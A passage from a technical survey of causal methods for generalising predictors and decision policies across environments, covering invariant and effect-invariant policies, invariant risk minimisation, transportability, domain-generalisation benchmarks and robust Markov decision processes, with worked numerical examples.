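In a harder experiment, they replaced the two genetic factors in the data with an unstable covariate, which was the dose predicted from those factors multiplied by a number that differed between clusters. This recreates the structure of the dosing example. The invariant method now achieved a higher reward than the other two on most of the test clusters, and came close to a version that was told in advance which covariate to avoid. On one cluster it failed to exclude the unstable covariate, possibly because the relation changed too little among the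 three training clusters for the test to detect.

Among sets with similar training rewards, those with larger p-values also tended to do better in the test cluster. A p-value may therefore be a useful rough measure of stability even where no set is exactly invariant. However, the planted change was exactly the kind the method is designed to detect, so the study does not show how often real medical covariates behave this way.

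### When only the effects are stable

A policy does not need the whole distribution of the reward to stay the same. Suppose patients in one region recover more often than similar patients elsewhere, and the difference is the same under either dose. There may then be no invariant set of recorded covariates, but the better dose for each patient is the same in every region.

Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2024), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, weaken this requirement. They call a set of covariates effect-invariant if, given those covariates, the difference in average reward between each action and a baseline action is the same across environments. These differences determine which action is best, so a policy that maximises them in training also maximises them in a new environment. The level of the reward may still change, so a policy's expected reward in training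 no longer indicates its expected reward elsewhere. They provide tests of this condition that do not assume a causal graph or a structural causal model, and apply them to simulated data and to data from a mobile health intervention.

### Imitating an expert

Some logs record what an expert did but not how well it worked. Imitation learning can use such logs to train a policy that copies the expert's actions, but this policy can also pick up unstable relations. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, assume that each observation combines a state, which determines the expert's action, with noise variables that behave differently in each environment. Their method learns to separate the two and bases the policy on the state alone.

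The method trains a neural network to extract the state. A second network predicts the environment from the extracted state, and training penalises the first network when this prediction is easy. The state and the noise must share as little information as possible and together predict the next observation. A further penalty discourages actions that would lead to observations unlike those the expert encountered. Without it, small errors could accumulate until the policy reached situations for which it had no examples.

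Bica and colleagues tested the method on intensive-care records, where the task was to copy clinicians' decisions about mechanical ventilation. They added a variable that agreed with the clinician's decision in 10% and 20% of cases in the two training environments, and in 80% of cases in the test environment. A policy that did the opposite of this variable would match the clinicians 80% to 90% of the time in training but 20% of the time in the test. The invariant method matched 85.5% of decisions in the test environment, compared with 76.6% to 79.4% for eight other methods, four of which used a penalty from invariant risk minimisation, another approach to learning stable predictors. It also performed best on four simulated control tasks with planted or altered features.

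As in the warfarin study, Bica and colleagues added the unstable variable themselves. They also make some stricter assumptions than Saengkyongam and colleagues. They assume that there are no hidden confounders and that the state has the same distribution in every environment. A hospital with sicker patients would violate the second assumption even if its clinicians followed the same rules. Bica and colleagues give no bound on the error in new environments. A policy that faithfully copies a flawed expert will also repeat the expert's mistakes.

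### Using stable information to adapt faster

Ignoring unstable information is sensible when a policy cannot learn after deployment. A policy that can observe rewards in the new environment may be able to learn how the unstable covariates behave there. In the running example, only the weight of X₁ in the expected rewards depends on the environment, so if the weight of X₂ is already known, only the weight of X₁ remains to be learned. In an environment with γₑ = −1 and αₑ = 0, learning it would raise the expected reward from 0.798 to 0.977.

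*Invariance-based dynamic regret minimization* (Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister, 2026) develops this idea for rewards that are linear in p features of the covariates and the action. The coefficients have a fixed part and a part that can change over time, and the two parts act on uncorrelated combinations of the features. The algorithm finds these combinations and estimates the fixed part from a long historical log. Once online, it learns only the changing part, choosing at each step the action with the highest plausible reward given the data. This leads it to try actions whose rewards are uncertain.

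Regret here means the total shortfall, over T decisions, compared with always choosing the best action. If the coefficients stay fixed during those decisions, the regret bound for standard algorithms is proportional to p√T, up to logarithmic factors, where p is the number of dimensions. Lazzaretto and colleagues replace p with the number of changing dimensions, provided that the historical log is sufficiently longer than T and varies enough in every direction. If only two of ten dimensions change, the leading term of the bound falls by a factor of about five.

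Their simulations agree with the theory. In one test, the new algorithm was given the stable dimensions in advance. With two changing dimensions, its regret over 100 decisions stayed roughly constant as the total number of dimensions rose from 3 to 10, while a standard algorithm's regret kept increasing. In another test, the new algorithm inferred the stable dimensions from logs of 1,000 to 8,000 records, and its regret over 500 decisions was still lower than the standard algorithm's for every log length.

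Mistakes in the split are not equally harmful. If the algorithm treats a stable direction as changing, it re-estimates something it had already estimated and adapts more slowly. If it treats a changing direction as stable, it keeps using an outdated historical average, and the resulting loss grows with the difference between that average and the current value. All the tests used simulated data that satisfied the linear model, and the coefficients stayed fixed throughout each online phase. Lazzaretto and colleagues suggest handling changes during that phase with existing methods that discard or discount older observations, applied only to the changing part.

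## What training environments reveal about unseen ones

Many policies and predictors cannot learn after deployment, so someone has to choose them from training data alone. The earlier results identify the best choice when the model is known and the set of environments is specified. But several models can produce the same training data. If the best predictor differs between these models, more data from the same environments will not show which predictor to use.

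### When training data determine the best predictor

Christiansen and colleagues call the favourable case "distribution generalisation". Their definition starts from a training distribution, a class of models that might have produced it, and a set of interventions. Generalisation is possible if, for every ε > 0, a single predictor comes within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case error under these interventions in every model of the class that fits the training distribution. The same predictor must meet this condition in all these models because the training data cannot show which of them is correct.

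The condition holds if the training distribution determines the joint distribution of covariates and outcome after every intervention in the set, but it can also hold otherwise. For example, if the set includes an intervention that removes confounding, the causal function is minimax optimal, so knowing that function is enough even if the covariates' new distribution is unknown.

Their impossibility example builds on the earlier problem of a hidden variable H with no known unit. With convenient coefficients, the assignments are:

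- A := N_A
- H := σN_H
- X := A + N_X + H/σ
- Y := X + N_Y + H/σ

All the noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. Since H/σ is N_H, σ does not affect the distribution of A, X and Y. It matters only after an intervention that sets X := H. Then H/σ equals X/σ, so Y = (1 + 1/σ)X + N_Y, and the predictor bX has an error of 1 + (1 − (b − 1)σ)².

| σ | Best slope | Error of best slope | Error of slope 1 (causal) | Error of slope 1.5 | Error of slope 2 |
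|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 82 |

No slope is close to the best in every row. The causal slope always has an error of 2 where 1 is achievable, and the error of any other slope grows without limit as σ increases. A is a valid instrument, so the data identify the causal slope. The failure comes entirely from the kind of intervention, because setting X := H neither removes nor preserves the confounding. Christiansen and colleagues prove that generalisation is possible if the set of interventions contains a confounding-removing one or consists only of confounding-preserving ones, provided the data identify the causal function and the interventions keep X within its training range.

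### Leaving the range of the training data

Suppose the doses in the training data run from 0 to 10 mg and a new hospital gives up to 12 mg. Two continuous curves can agree up to 10 mg and then differ by any amount beyond it. So if the causal function may be any continuous function, generalisation to that hospital is impossible, even with perfect knowledge of the curve up to 10 mg.

An assumption about the shape of the curve can fill the gap if it lets the values inside the range determine those outside it. For example, the curve could be a polynomial of fixed degree, or a smooth curve that continues as a straight line outside the range. A model can then generalise even to distributions that are very far from the training distribution by any of the usual distances, which a small ball around the training data would exclude. Christiansen and colleagues use the straight-line assumption in their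 estimation method, NILE, which estimates the causal curve inside the range with an instrument and extends it linearly beyond.

A weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose that the causal function never has a slope steeper than K, and that the interventions move X at most a distance δ outside its range. Two such functions that agree inside the range can differ by at most 2δK at that distance. If the set contains a confounding-removing intervention, using the wrong one raises the worst-case error by at most

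4δ²K² + 4δK · sd(ξ),

where ξ is the part of Y that the causal function leaves unexplained. The first term is the square of 2δK, and the second bounds the contribution of confounding. With a slope of at most 0.5 per mg, a distance of 2 mg and a standard deviation of 1, the bound is 8. The causal function's own error is only 1, so even this short step outside the range leaves little of the guarantee.

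The same difficulty arises when the environment affects X through an outside variable, such as an anchor. If the anchor's effect on X could be any continuous function, a new value of the anchor moves X by an unknown amount. With hidden confounding, generalisation then fails even if the effect of X on Y is known to be linear. This is why anchor regression extends to nonlinear systems only under strong assumptions. A new hospital can raise the same problem because it is a new category, and there are no earlier records of its effect on X.

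Researchers have responded to these limits by assuming that observed invariances persist, supplying a causal graph, or preparing for every model that fits the data.

### Assuming that observed invariances persist

Invariant causal prediction and the invariant policies of the previous section look for stable sets among the recorded covariates. In a photograph, the recorded covariates are pixels, and no set of pixels corresponds to the shape of a cow. If most training photographs show cows on pasture and camels in deserts, a classifier may learn to recognise the background and then fail on a cow at the beach.

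Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning the stable features along with the predictor. A representation Φ turns each input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the pair with the lowest total error over the training environments, on the condition that w is the best classifier for those features in every one of them. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, the practical version minimises the average over environments of

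Rₑ(w, Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rₑ(w, Φ)‖².

Here Rₑ is the error in environment e, and the second term penalises any environment in which a small change to w would reduce the error.

The method is meant to work in every valid environment. Arjovsky and colleagues count an intervention as valid if the graph still has no cycles, the average of Y given its direct causes stays the same, and the variance of Y given those causes remains within a finite range. This allows the noise in Y to change, which invariant causal prediction does not. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with X₁ := N₁, Y := X₁ + N_Y and X₂ := Y + N₂. For example, all the noise variances could be 1 in one environment, and the variance of N_Y could be 4 in another.

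| Covariates used | Coefficients, environment 1 | Coefficients, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

Only the regression on X₁ keeps the same coefficient, but invariant causal prediction would still reject X₁ because the regression's residual variance rises from 1 to 4.

Whether invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds an invariant predictor can depend on the number of training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with two labels, 1 and −1, and two groups of normally distributed features. Invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment. Each environmental feature has an average of m for one label and −m for the other, where m depends on the environment. The learner observes only a mixture of these features. If the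 mixture is linear and there are more training environments than environmental features, IRM finds the predictor that uses only invariant features, apart from exceptional cases. With as many environments as environmental features, or fewer, some predictor that relies on environmental features satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower training error than the invariant predictor, so IRM selects it instead.

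The proof constructs such a predictor. If a normally distributed feature has averages m and −m in the two classes and variance v, the best classifier gives it a weight of 2m/v in the log-odds. A combination of environmental features therefore looks invariant if its m/v is the same in every training environment. This gives one equation per environment and one unknown weight per feature. A solution exists if there are at least as many features as environments and the averages are linearly independent.

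For example, suppose two environmental features each have variance 1, and their averages for label 1 are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. Their sum has an average of 3 and a variance of 2 in both. A classifier based on the sum is right 98% of the time in both environments, while one based on a single invariant feature with average 1 and variance 1 is right 84% of the time. In a new environment where the averages are −1 and −2, the first classifier is right only 2% of the time and the second is still right 84% of the time. A third training environment with averages of 2 and −2 would have ruled out the sum and every other combination of the two features. But photographs may differ in hundreds of environmental features, and few datasets have that many environments.

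For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training data and all the features elsewhere. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features, so the penalty hardly distinguishes it from a truly invariant predictor. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly all inputs lie far from the training data, and the predictor behaves like one trained only to minimise average error on the pooled data. The theorem shows that such predictors exist but doesn't show that training would find one.

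*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of IRM can also miss natural invariances, even in very simple problems close to those that motivated it, and can do worse in new environments than ordinary training. Lu and colleagues try to repair the nonlinear case with stronger assumptions. They require the distribution of the hidden features, given the label and the environment, to belong to a certain family, and they exclude unobserved confounders. They can then recover the features up to simple transformations and find all the direct causes of the label.

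### Supplying a graph

A causal graph can justify conclusions that no comparison of training environments would support. In the theory of transportability, Pearl and Bareinboim's selection diagrams, which mark the mechanisms that may differ between two populations, serve this purpose. Suppose that a trial finds that a drug cures 80% of patients under 65 and 50% of older ones, and that only the age distribution differs in a second country. Then

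P*(cure | do(drug)) = Σ P(cure | do(drug), age) P*(age),

where the sum runs over the age groups and the asterisk marks the second country. If 70% of the trial's patients were under 65, the overall cure rate was 71%. If only 30% of patients in the second country are, the formula gives 59%, without a trial there.

This step is legitimate when age and treatment together d-separate the outcome from the marks of difference in the graph, after the arrows into the treatment are deleted. If the drug may act differently in the second country, the outcome itself needs a mark, and trial data from the first country cannot determine the cure rate in the second. A modeller who wrongly omits that mark will still calculate a cure rate of 59%.

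A graph can also reveal several stable relations and leave open which one to use. In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) divide the covariates into stable ones, whose mechanisms stay fixed, and mutable ones, whose mechanisms vary. They assume that every mechanism that may change in deployment already differs between at least two training environments. The candidate predictors have the form

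E[Y | x_S, do(x_M)],

where x_S contains some or all of the stable covariates and x_M the mutable ones. Treating the mutable covariates as if someone had set them discards what they reveal about Y through their own changing mechanisms, but keeps their effect on other variables.

Liu and colleagues prove that using all the stable covariates is optimal if Y does not directly affect any variable downstream of a mutable variable that it also directly affects. Without this condition, using all of them can be worse than using none. Suppose that 80% of patients have an infection and hospitals send each sample to one of two laboratories. Laboratory A detects 75% of infections and gives no false positives, while laboratory B's results are positive half the time, whether or not the patient is infected. Hospitals differ in which patients' samples they send to each laboratory, so the choice of laboratory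 is mutable. The test result is stable given the infection and the laboratory.

The predictor that uses the test result gives a probability of infection of 1 after a positive result from A, 0.5 after a negative one, and 0.8 after any result from B. If a hospital sends samples from infected patients to A and all the others to B, this predictor's average squared error is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.178. A predictor that ignores the test and answers 0.8 for everyone has an error of 0.16 in every hospital. The first predictor does worse because, in this hospital, a sample sent to B means the patient is not infected.

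This is consistent with the earlier result that more stable information never makes the best invariant policy worse. That result concerned the distribution of reward given what the policy observes. Here the stable quantity is a distribution after an intervention, and real hospitals do not assign laboratories independently of the infection.

To choose a subset, Liu and colleagues estimate the worst case for each candidate by training a neural network to set the mutable variables as harmfully as possible. They tested the method on records from an Alzheimer's study, predicting a score for difficulty with daily activities from brain volumes and other data. They divided the patients into seven age groups, trained on four and tested on the other three. They grouped subsets that must give the same predictions, which reduced the number to evaluate from about 33.6 million to 25,307 and the estimated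 computing time from 6.4 years to 42 hours.

Across three random splits, the highest error in any test group averaged 0.89 for the proposed method, 1.07 for choosing among the same predictors by validation error, 1.14 for anchor regression, 1.22 for IRM and 1.40 for ordinary regression. The ranking is uncertain because there were only three splits and some age groups had only 27 or 42 patients. The method also had to learn the graph from the data, which required assuming faithfulness and no hidden confounders.

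### Preparing for every model that fits

Sometimes the data and the graph only narrow the answer to a range. In the dosing example, suppose that the share of carriers and the effect of the drug are known to be the same in a new region, but nothing is known about the marker there. The value of following the marker could then be anything from 0 to 1, so it is only partially identified, while the value of giving everyone the high dose is exactly 0.6. This is enough to show that giving everyone the high dose has the better worst case, even though the exact value of following the marker is unknown.

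*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* applies this idea to linear prediction with hidden confounding. As in anchor regression, the worst case covers the permitted shifts for a given model. Here it also covers every model that fits the training environments.

The training data identify the causal coefficients only in directions in which the training environments shifted the covariates. Suppose that they shifted X₁ but never X₂, and that the causal coefficient of X₂ is known only to lie between −1 and 1. If a new environment shifts X₂ with mean square s, a predictor that gives X₂ the weight b incurs an extra error of (β₂ − b)²s, where β₂ is the true coefficient. The worst possibility is the end of the interval farther from b, which makes the extra error (1 + |b|)²s. Suppose also that X₂ has variance 1, is uncorrelated with X₁, and has a best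 weight of 0.5 in unshifted data. Minimising

(b − 0.5)² + (1 + |b|)²s

gives b = (0.5 − s)/(1 + s) as long as s is below 0.5, and b = 0 for larger shifts.

| Mean square of the unseen shift | Best weight on X₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 |

The paper proves that, in general, the best predictor ignores the covariates in unseen directions when shifts in those directions are large, and uses them in part when the shifts are smaller. Even the lowest achievable worst-case error grows in proportion to the size of the unseen shift, because an ignored covariate still affects Y. The theorem requires a bound on the size of the causal coefficients, like the interval from −1 to 1 above, because without one the worst-case error is infinite for every predictor.

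In simulations and in data on gene activity, the ranking of methods depended on whether the test shifts were new. The gene data provided 28 prediction problems with three covariate genes each. The training data combined unaltered cells with cells in which one covariate gene had been altered, and the test data contained varying proportions of cells in which a different covariate gene had been altered. When the test data contained no new alterations, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. When it contained any, both did worse than least squares, and the predictor designed for unseen shifts did better than all three. Its lead grew with the proportion of new alterations.

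That method uses data from several environments and requires no causal graph. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim developed a related framework, partial transportability, at about the same time. It starts from knowledge about the causal graph and bounds quantities, such as a classifier's error in a new population, that the graph and the available data do not determine exactly. The graph can narrow the bounds, but they then depend on the graph being correct.

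### Tests on real shifts

The largest comparisons have not favoured causal methods. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed, a common testing framework for image classification, to compare methods designed for new domains, including IRM. None systematically outperformed ordinary training. A 2023 benchmark called TableShift gave a similar result for tabular data about people. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports the same pattern for most methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real shifts. However, its own causally motivated method improved on ordinary training in almost all the WILDS datasets it used.

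These comparisons test algorithms, which may fail to find stable features even if such features exist. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt instead chose features based on published research and expert advice. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and tested each model in a domain excluded from its training data. When predicting diabetes diagnoses, for example, the domains were racial groups.

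Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task by their relation to the outcome. Of the 25 features in the diabetes data, they labelled four causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features added those, such as obesity, that diabetes may also influence. Six others, including high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes. They then trained about 42,000 models with standard, robust and causal methods.

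| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy in the new domain, within error bars | All features, in 16 of 16 tasks |
| Causal features often did little more than predict the commoner outcome | 7 of 16 tasks |
| Significantly smaller loss of accuracy with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 tasks |
| Adding probable effects of the outcome improved accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 tasks |
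| Causal learning methods improved on standard models with arguably causal features | 0 of 8 tasks |

Accuracy fell less with the causal features than with all features in only one task, hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome. Nastl and Hardt applied invariant causal prediction to six tasks, and it returned causes in only one. Tests on a further 468,000 models showed that the main result did not depend on the label of any one feature. The only odd result came from predicting whether students answer a question correctly. Some models did better without the feature for the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause.

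Nastl and Hardt argue that the theorems' assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, though they do not dispute the theorems themselves. They also suggest why using every feature works so well. If domains differ mainly in how common each type of person is, the best classifier is nearly the same in all of them, and a flexible model trained on all the features comes close to it. Saengkyongam and colleagues' result on pooled data follows the same logic.

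Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while many of the other features had stable relations. The paper's explanation is that the labels were wrong or that hidden confounders distorted the relations (a possibility Nastl and Hardt had acknowledged). In either case, the experiments did not test predictors that satisfy the theory, so the results are compatible with the theorems. Machlanski and colleagues also concede that, in practice, careful experts chose the causes and did not pick out the stable features.

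The reply also argues that the shifts may have been too mild. Its demonstration uses simulated data in which Y := ax + s·bᵀr + noise, with s = 1 in training. A predictor that used x alone did better than one that used everything when s changed to −1, and worse when s stayed at 1. If r is a single variable, both coefficients are 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1, the mean squared error is 1 + s² without r and 1 + (1 − s)² with it. Leaving out r therefore reduces the error only if s falls below half its training value. Machlanski and colleagues call r non-causal, but r enters the equation that produces Y, so the simulation shows the danger of relying on any unstable feature and little about causes as such.

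Another reply is that the theorems are about performance in the worst environment, whereas Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy on one out-of-domain test set per task. These measures can rank methods differently. The method in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) was only competitive with others on average accuracy across real domains, but had the highest accuracy in the worst domain. In the 2026 tests of causal regularization on retinal cells, the results for typical and large errors differed in a similar way.

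A benchmark rewards causal predictors only if using non-causal features makes predictions worse in the test domain. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) derive that, for this to happen, the correlation between these features and the outcome must reverse in the test domain or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. They also show that benchmarks with such a reversal lack the usual strong positive correlation between models' accuracy in the training domain and in the new one. Researchers can therefore use this accuracy correlation to check whether a benchmark is suitable before comparing methods on it. Nastl and Hardt argue that advocates of causal methods should supply suitable real datasets, and name two medical candidates: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside the hospital, and predicting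 hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system.

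## Decisions in sequence and changing transition mechanisms

In the decisions considered so far, an action affected only its own reward. But a dose given today may also change the patient's condition tomorrow, and therefore the choice of the next dose. The mechanism that determines how the condition changes can also differ between environments, and its effects accumulate over time.

### A Markov decision process as a causal model

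A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward for each move. The past affects the next state only through the current state and action. A policy's value is the expected discounted sum of its rewards,

E[R₀ + λR₁ + λ²R₂ + …],

where the discount factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Written as an SCM, the process has three assignments for every time step t:

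- Aₜ := π(Sₜ, Mₜ)
- Sₜ₊₁ := f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Nₜ)
- Rₜ := r(Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₊₁)

Here Mₜ and Nₜ are noise terms. The graph repeats one pattern over time and has no cycles, because no arrow points backwards in time. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) show in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* that any such process has an SCM of this kind, even if the policy depends on only part of the state. Changing the policy intervenes on the actions, while changing the environment intervenes on f and so alters every transition.

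For example, a warehouse robot handles a heavy crate that is either at a sloping dock or away from it. When the crate is away, the robot can do chores, which earns 0.3 and leaves the crate where it is, or push the crate, which earns nothing. The floor's friction, c, is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. A push moves the crate to the dock with probability 1 − c. When the crate is at the dock, the robot earns 1 per step, and the crate stays there with probability c and otherwise slides away. Higher friction therefore makes the crate harder to move to the dock but more likely to stay there.

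With λ = 0.9, chores are worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. The values of always pushing solve two linear equations:

V(away) = 0.9[(1 − c)V(dock) + cV(away)]

V(dock) = 1 + 0.9[cV(dock) + (1 − c)V(away)]

| Friction | Always push, crate away | Always push, crate at dock | Always do chores, crate away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.68 | 5.32 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 5.50 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 3.91 | 6.09 | 3 |

Pushing is the better policy on every floor.

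### The worst-case Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the Bellman equation gives the value of a state as the highest sum, over the available actions, of the expected immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. A robust MDP adds an opponent who chooses the transition probabilities from a set 𝒫(s, a):

V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + λV(s′)].

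*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proves that this equation gives the highest robust policy value if the uncertainty set is rectangular. Rectangularity means that the opponent's choice for one state and action never restricts its choices for other states and actions or at later times. The opponent can then work backwards, first finding the worst future from each state and then choosing the worst transition into those futures. Without rectangularity, the most harmful transition now might rule out the most harmful one later. Iyengar took the condition from Epstein and Schneider, who used it to keep worst-case plans consistent with later choices.

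One can solve the equation by starting with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by λ. In the robot example, a rectangular opponent uses c = 0.8 when the robot pushes and c = 0.2 when the crate is at the dock. The values of "away" and "dock" are 0.3 and 1 after one round, 0.57 and 1.40 after two, and 3 and 3.85 in the limit. Pushing is then worth 0.9(0.2 × 3.85 + 0.8 × 3) = 2.85, which is less than the value of 3 from doing chores, so the robust policy is to do chores.

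Planning for the worst case adds little computation. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to bound the error in each estimated transition, and its robust algorithm has the same worst-case computational complexity as the ordinary one. In Iyengar's tests with 500 states and 10 actions, the robust calculation took about twice as long. In other small simulations, robust policies designed for 95% confidence earned about 15% less than ordinary ones when the estimated probabilities were correct, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case.

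### When one cause affects several transitions

Doing chores is the wrong choice for the robot, because pushing is better on every floor in the original set. The rectangular opponent uses high friction to stop the crate from reaching the dock and low friction to make it slide off. Always pushing is worth only 1.8 against this opponent, but 3.91 on the worst floor in the original set.

Friction is a common cause of all the transitions, but a rectangular set in effect gives each transition its own friction. The resulting guarantee is still valid because the larger set contains all the real floors. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) criticises rectangular sets for treating the transitions as unrelated, and proposes a model in which a few underlying factors determine all the transition probabilities. Letting the opponent choose each factor independently simplifies the model further, but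 *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that uncertainty about one factor is typically related to uncertainty about the others.

A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the opponent choose separately for each state but not for each action in that state, as *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) explains. This helps if a common cause links the actions available in one state. It doesn't help in the robot example, because friction links two different states.

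Whether a rectangular set is realistic also depends on how fast the environment changes. Iyengar compares road traffic, where delays may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, with data networks, where a message may return before anything has changed. If the warehouse floor keeps changing between wet and dry, friction could be high during every push and low whenever the crate is at the dock, and the value of 1.8 would be a realistic worst case.

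Without rectangularity, the problem can become much harder. The worst floor for a robot that always pushes has c = 0.8 if the crate starts away from the dock and c = 0.2 if it starts at the dock. The two worst-case values, 3.91 and 5.32, therefore come from different floors and do not satisfy a common Bellman equation. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example where no policy is best for every distribution of starting states.

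Grand-Clément also shows that even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all such problems quickly. In the proof, only the starting state gives a reward, so the opponent tries to delay every return to it. The opponent may use only certain routes, and the probabilities of entering each state must add up to 1. The longest delay is achievable exactly when some round trip visits every state once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is a well-known NP-hard problem. A single shared parameter, such as friction, avoids this difficulty because one can evaluate the policy at many values of the parameter and take the lowest result.

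### Planning while learning about the environment

A policy that acts repeatedly in one environment can learn about it from the results. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, after which the process returns to the start. Which action leads to the reward depends on the environment, which is unknown. A policy that uses only the current state can do no better than choose between the actions with equal probability every time, which has a worst-case value of 2.37 when λ = 0.9. A policy that also uses past results needs to choose at random only once. It then repeats the action if it led to the reward and switches if it did not, for a value of 4.29 in either environment.

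*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) develops a general framework for this kind of learning. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state and maintains a belief, a probability for each possible state. The causal version gives each state variable its own mechanism and represents a change of environment, or domain, as an intervention σ on these mechanisms. Each σ is a randomised local intervention, which changes a variable's value from i to j with some probability pᵢⱼ.

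If the shift is known, one substitutes the altered mechanisms and solves an ordinary POMDP. If it is unknown, the agent keeps a joint belief b(s, σ) over the state and the domain. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′, σ) ∝ P(o | s′) Σₛ b(s, σ)P(s′ | s, a; σ),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The belief has to be joint because one observation can provide information about both. If the robot initially considers friction of 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely, one failed push raises the probability of 0.8 from 50% to 80%.

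Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, for a finite number of steps, the value of the best plan is a piecewise linear and convex function of the joint belief. The expected reward of any fixed plan is an average weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief, and the best plan's value is the maximum of these linear functions. Standard POMDP algorithms depend on this property, but some other ways of representing unknown transitions do not preserve it. With finitely many domains, the result also follows from treating the domain as a hidden state variable that never changes. This enlarges the planning problem because each hidden state then has a copy for every domain.

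This planner maximises the average reward under its belief, not the worst-case reward. Suppose chores give a reward of 0.42 instead of 0.3, so doing them forever is worth 4.2, and friction is either 0.2 or 0.8.

| Policy, crate starting away | Friction 0.2 | Friction 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do chores | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| Always push | 4.68 | 3.91 | 4.29 |
| Push, but do chores forever if the first push fails | 4.59 | 4.12 | 4.35 |

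Doing chores gives the highest worst-case expected reward. A planner that considers the two floors equally likely would instead test the floor with a push, because on average the information adds more reward than the push loses. A planner using the worst-case rule would not run the test, because any push lowers the expected reward on the high-friction floor.

The framework requires a causal model, a set of possible shifts and a prior belief over them. Ceriscioli and Mohan support it with proofs instead of experiments. Different shifts may also produce the same data. If a fair coin starts landing heads 75% of the time, the shift may have turned half the tails into heads, or all the tails into heads and half the original heads into tails.

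Remapping a variable's values cannot represent every change either. With c = 0.5, the crate is at the dock after the next step with probability 0.5, whether the robot has just pushed it or it was already there. Any remapping of the next state changes both probabilities equally, so it cannot produce a floor with c = 0.8, where the probability is 0.2 after a push and 0.8 if the crate was already there. The modeller can avoid this limitation by making friction a state variable and intervening on it directly.

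### Finding the variables that matter over time

Sometimes the transitions stay the same but the observations change, as when a robot's camera shows a different background. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) study this case in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. In a block MDP, each observation, such as an image, can come from only one hidden state. The hidden state has the same dynamics in every environment, but the way it produces observations differs.

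For a one-step decision, knowing the direct causes of the reward is enough. A sequential decision also requires the causes of those causes. If the reward depends on the crate's position, its speed matters too, because speed affects the next position. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply invariant causal prediction repeatedly, first to the reward and then to the next values of the variables identified at each step. They prove that under suitable conditions this finds the reward's direct and indirect causes with high probability. For images, they train neural networks to learn an invariant representation, but this version lacks the guarantee. In their experiments, the approach generalised better than methods trained on one environment, or on several without searching for invariance. It would not solve the friction problem, because it assumes the dynamics are the same in every environment, and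 friction changes them.

### Combining logs from different domains

If the dynamics change, logs from several settings may each supply part of the new model. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of controlling an influenza strain in one region, using data on the same strain elsewhere and on related strains in that region. No single dataset describes the target setting, but each may come from a setting that shares some of its mechanisms.

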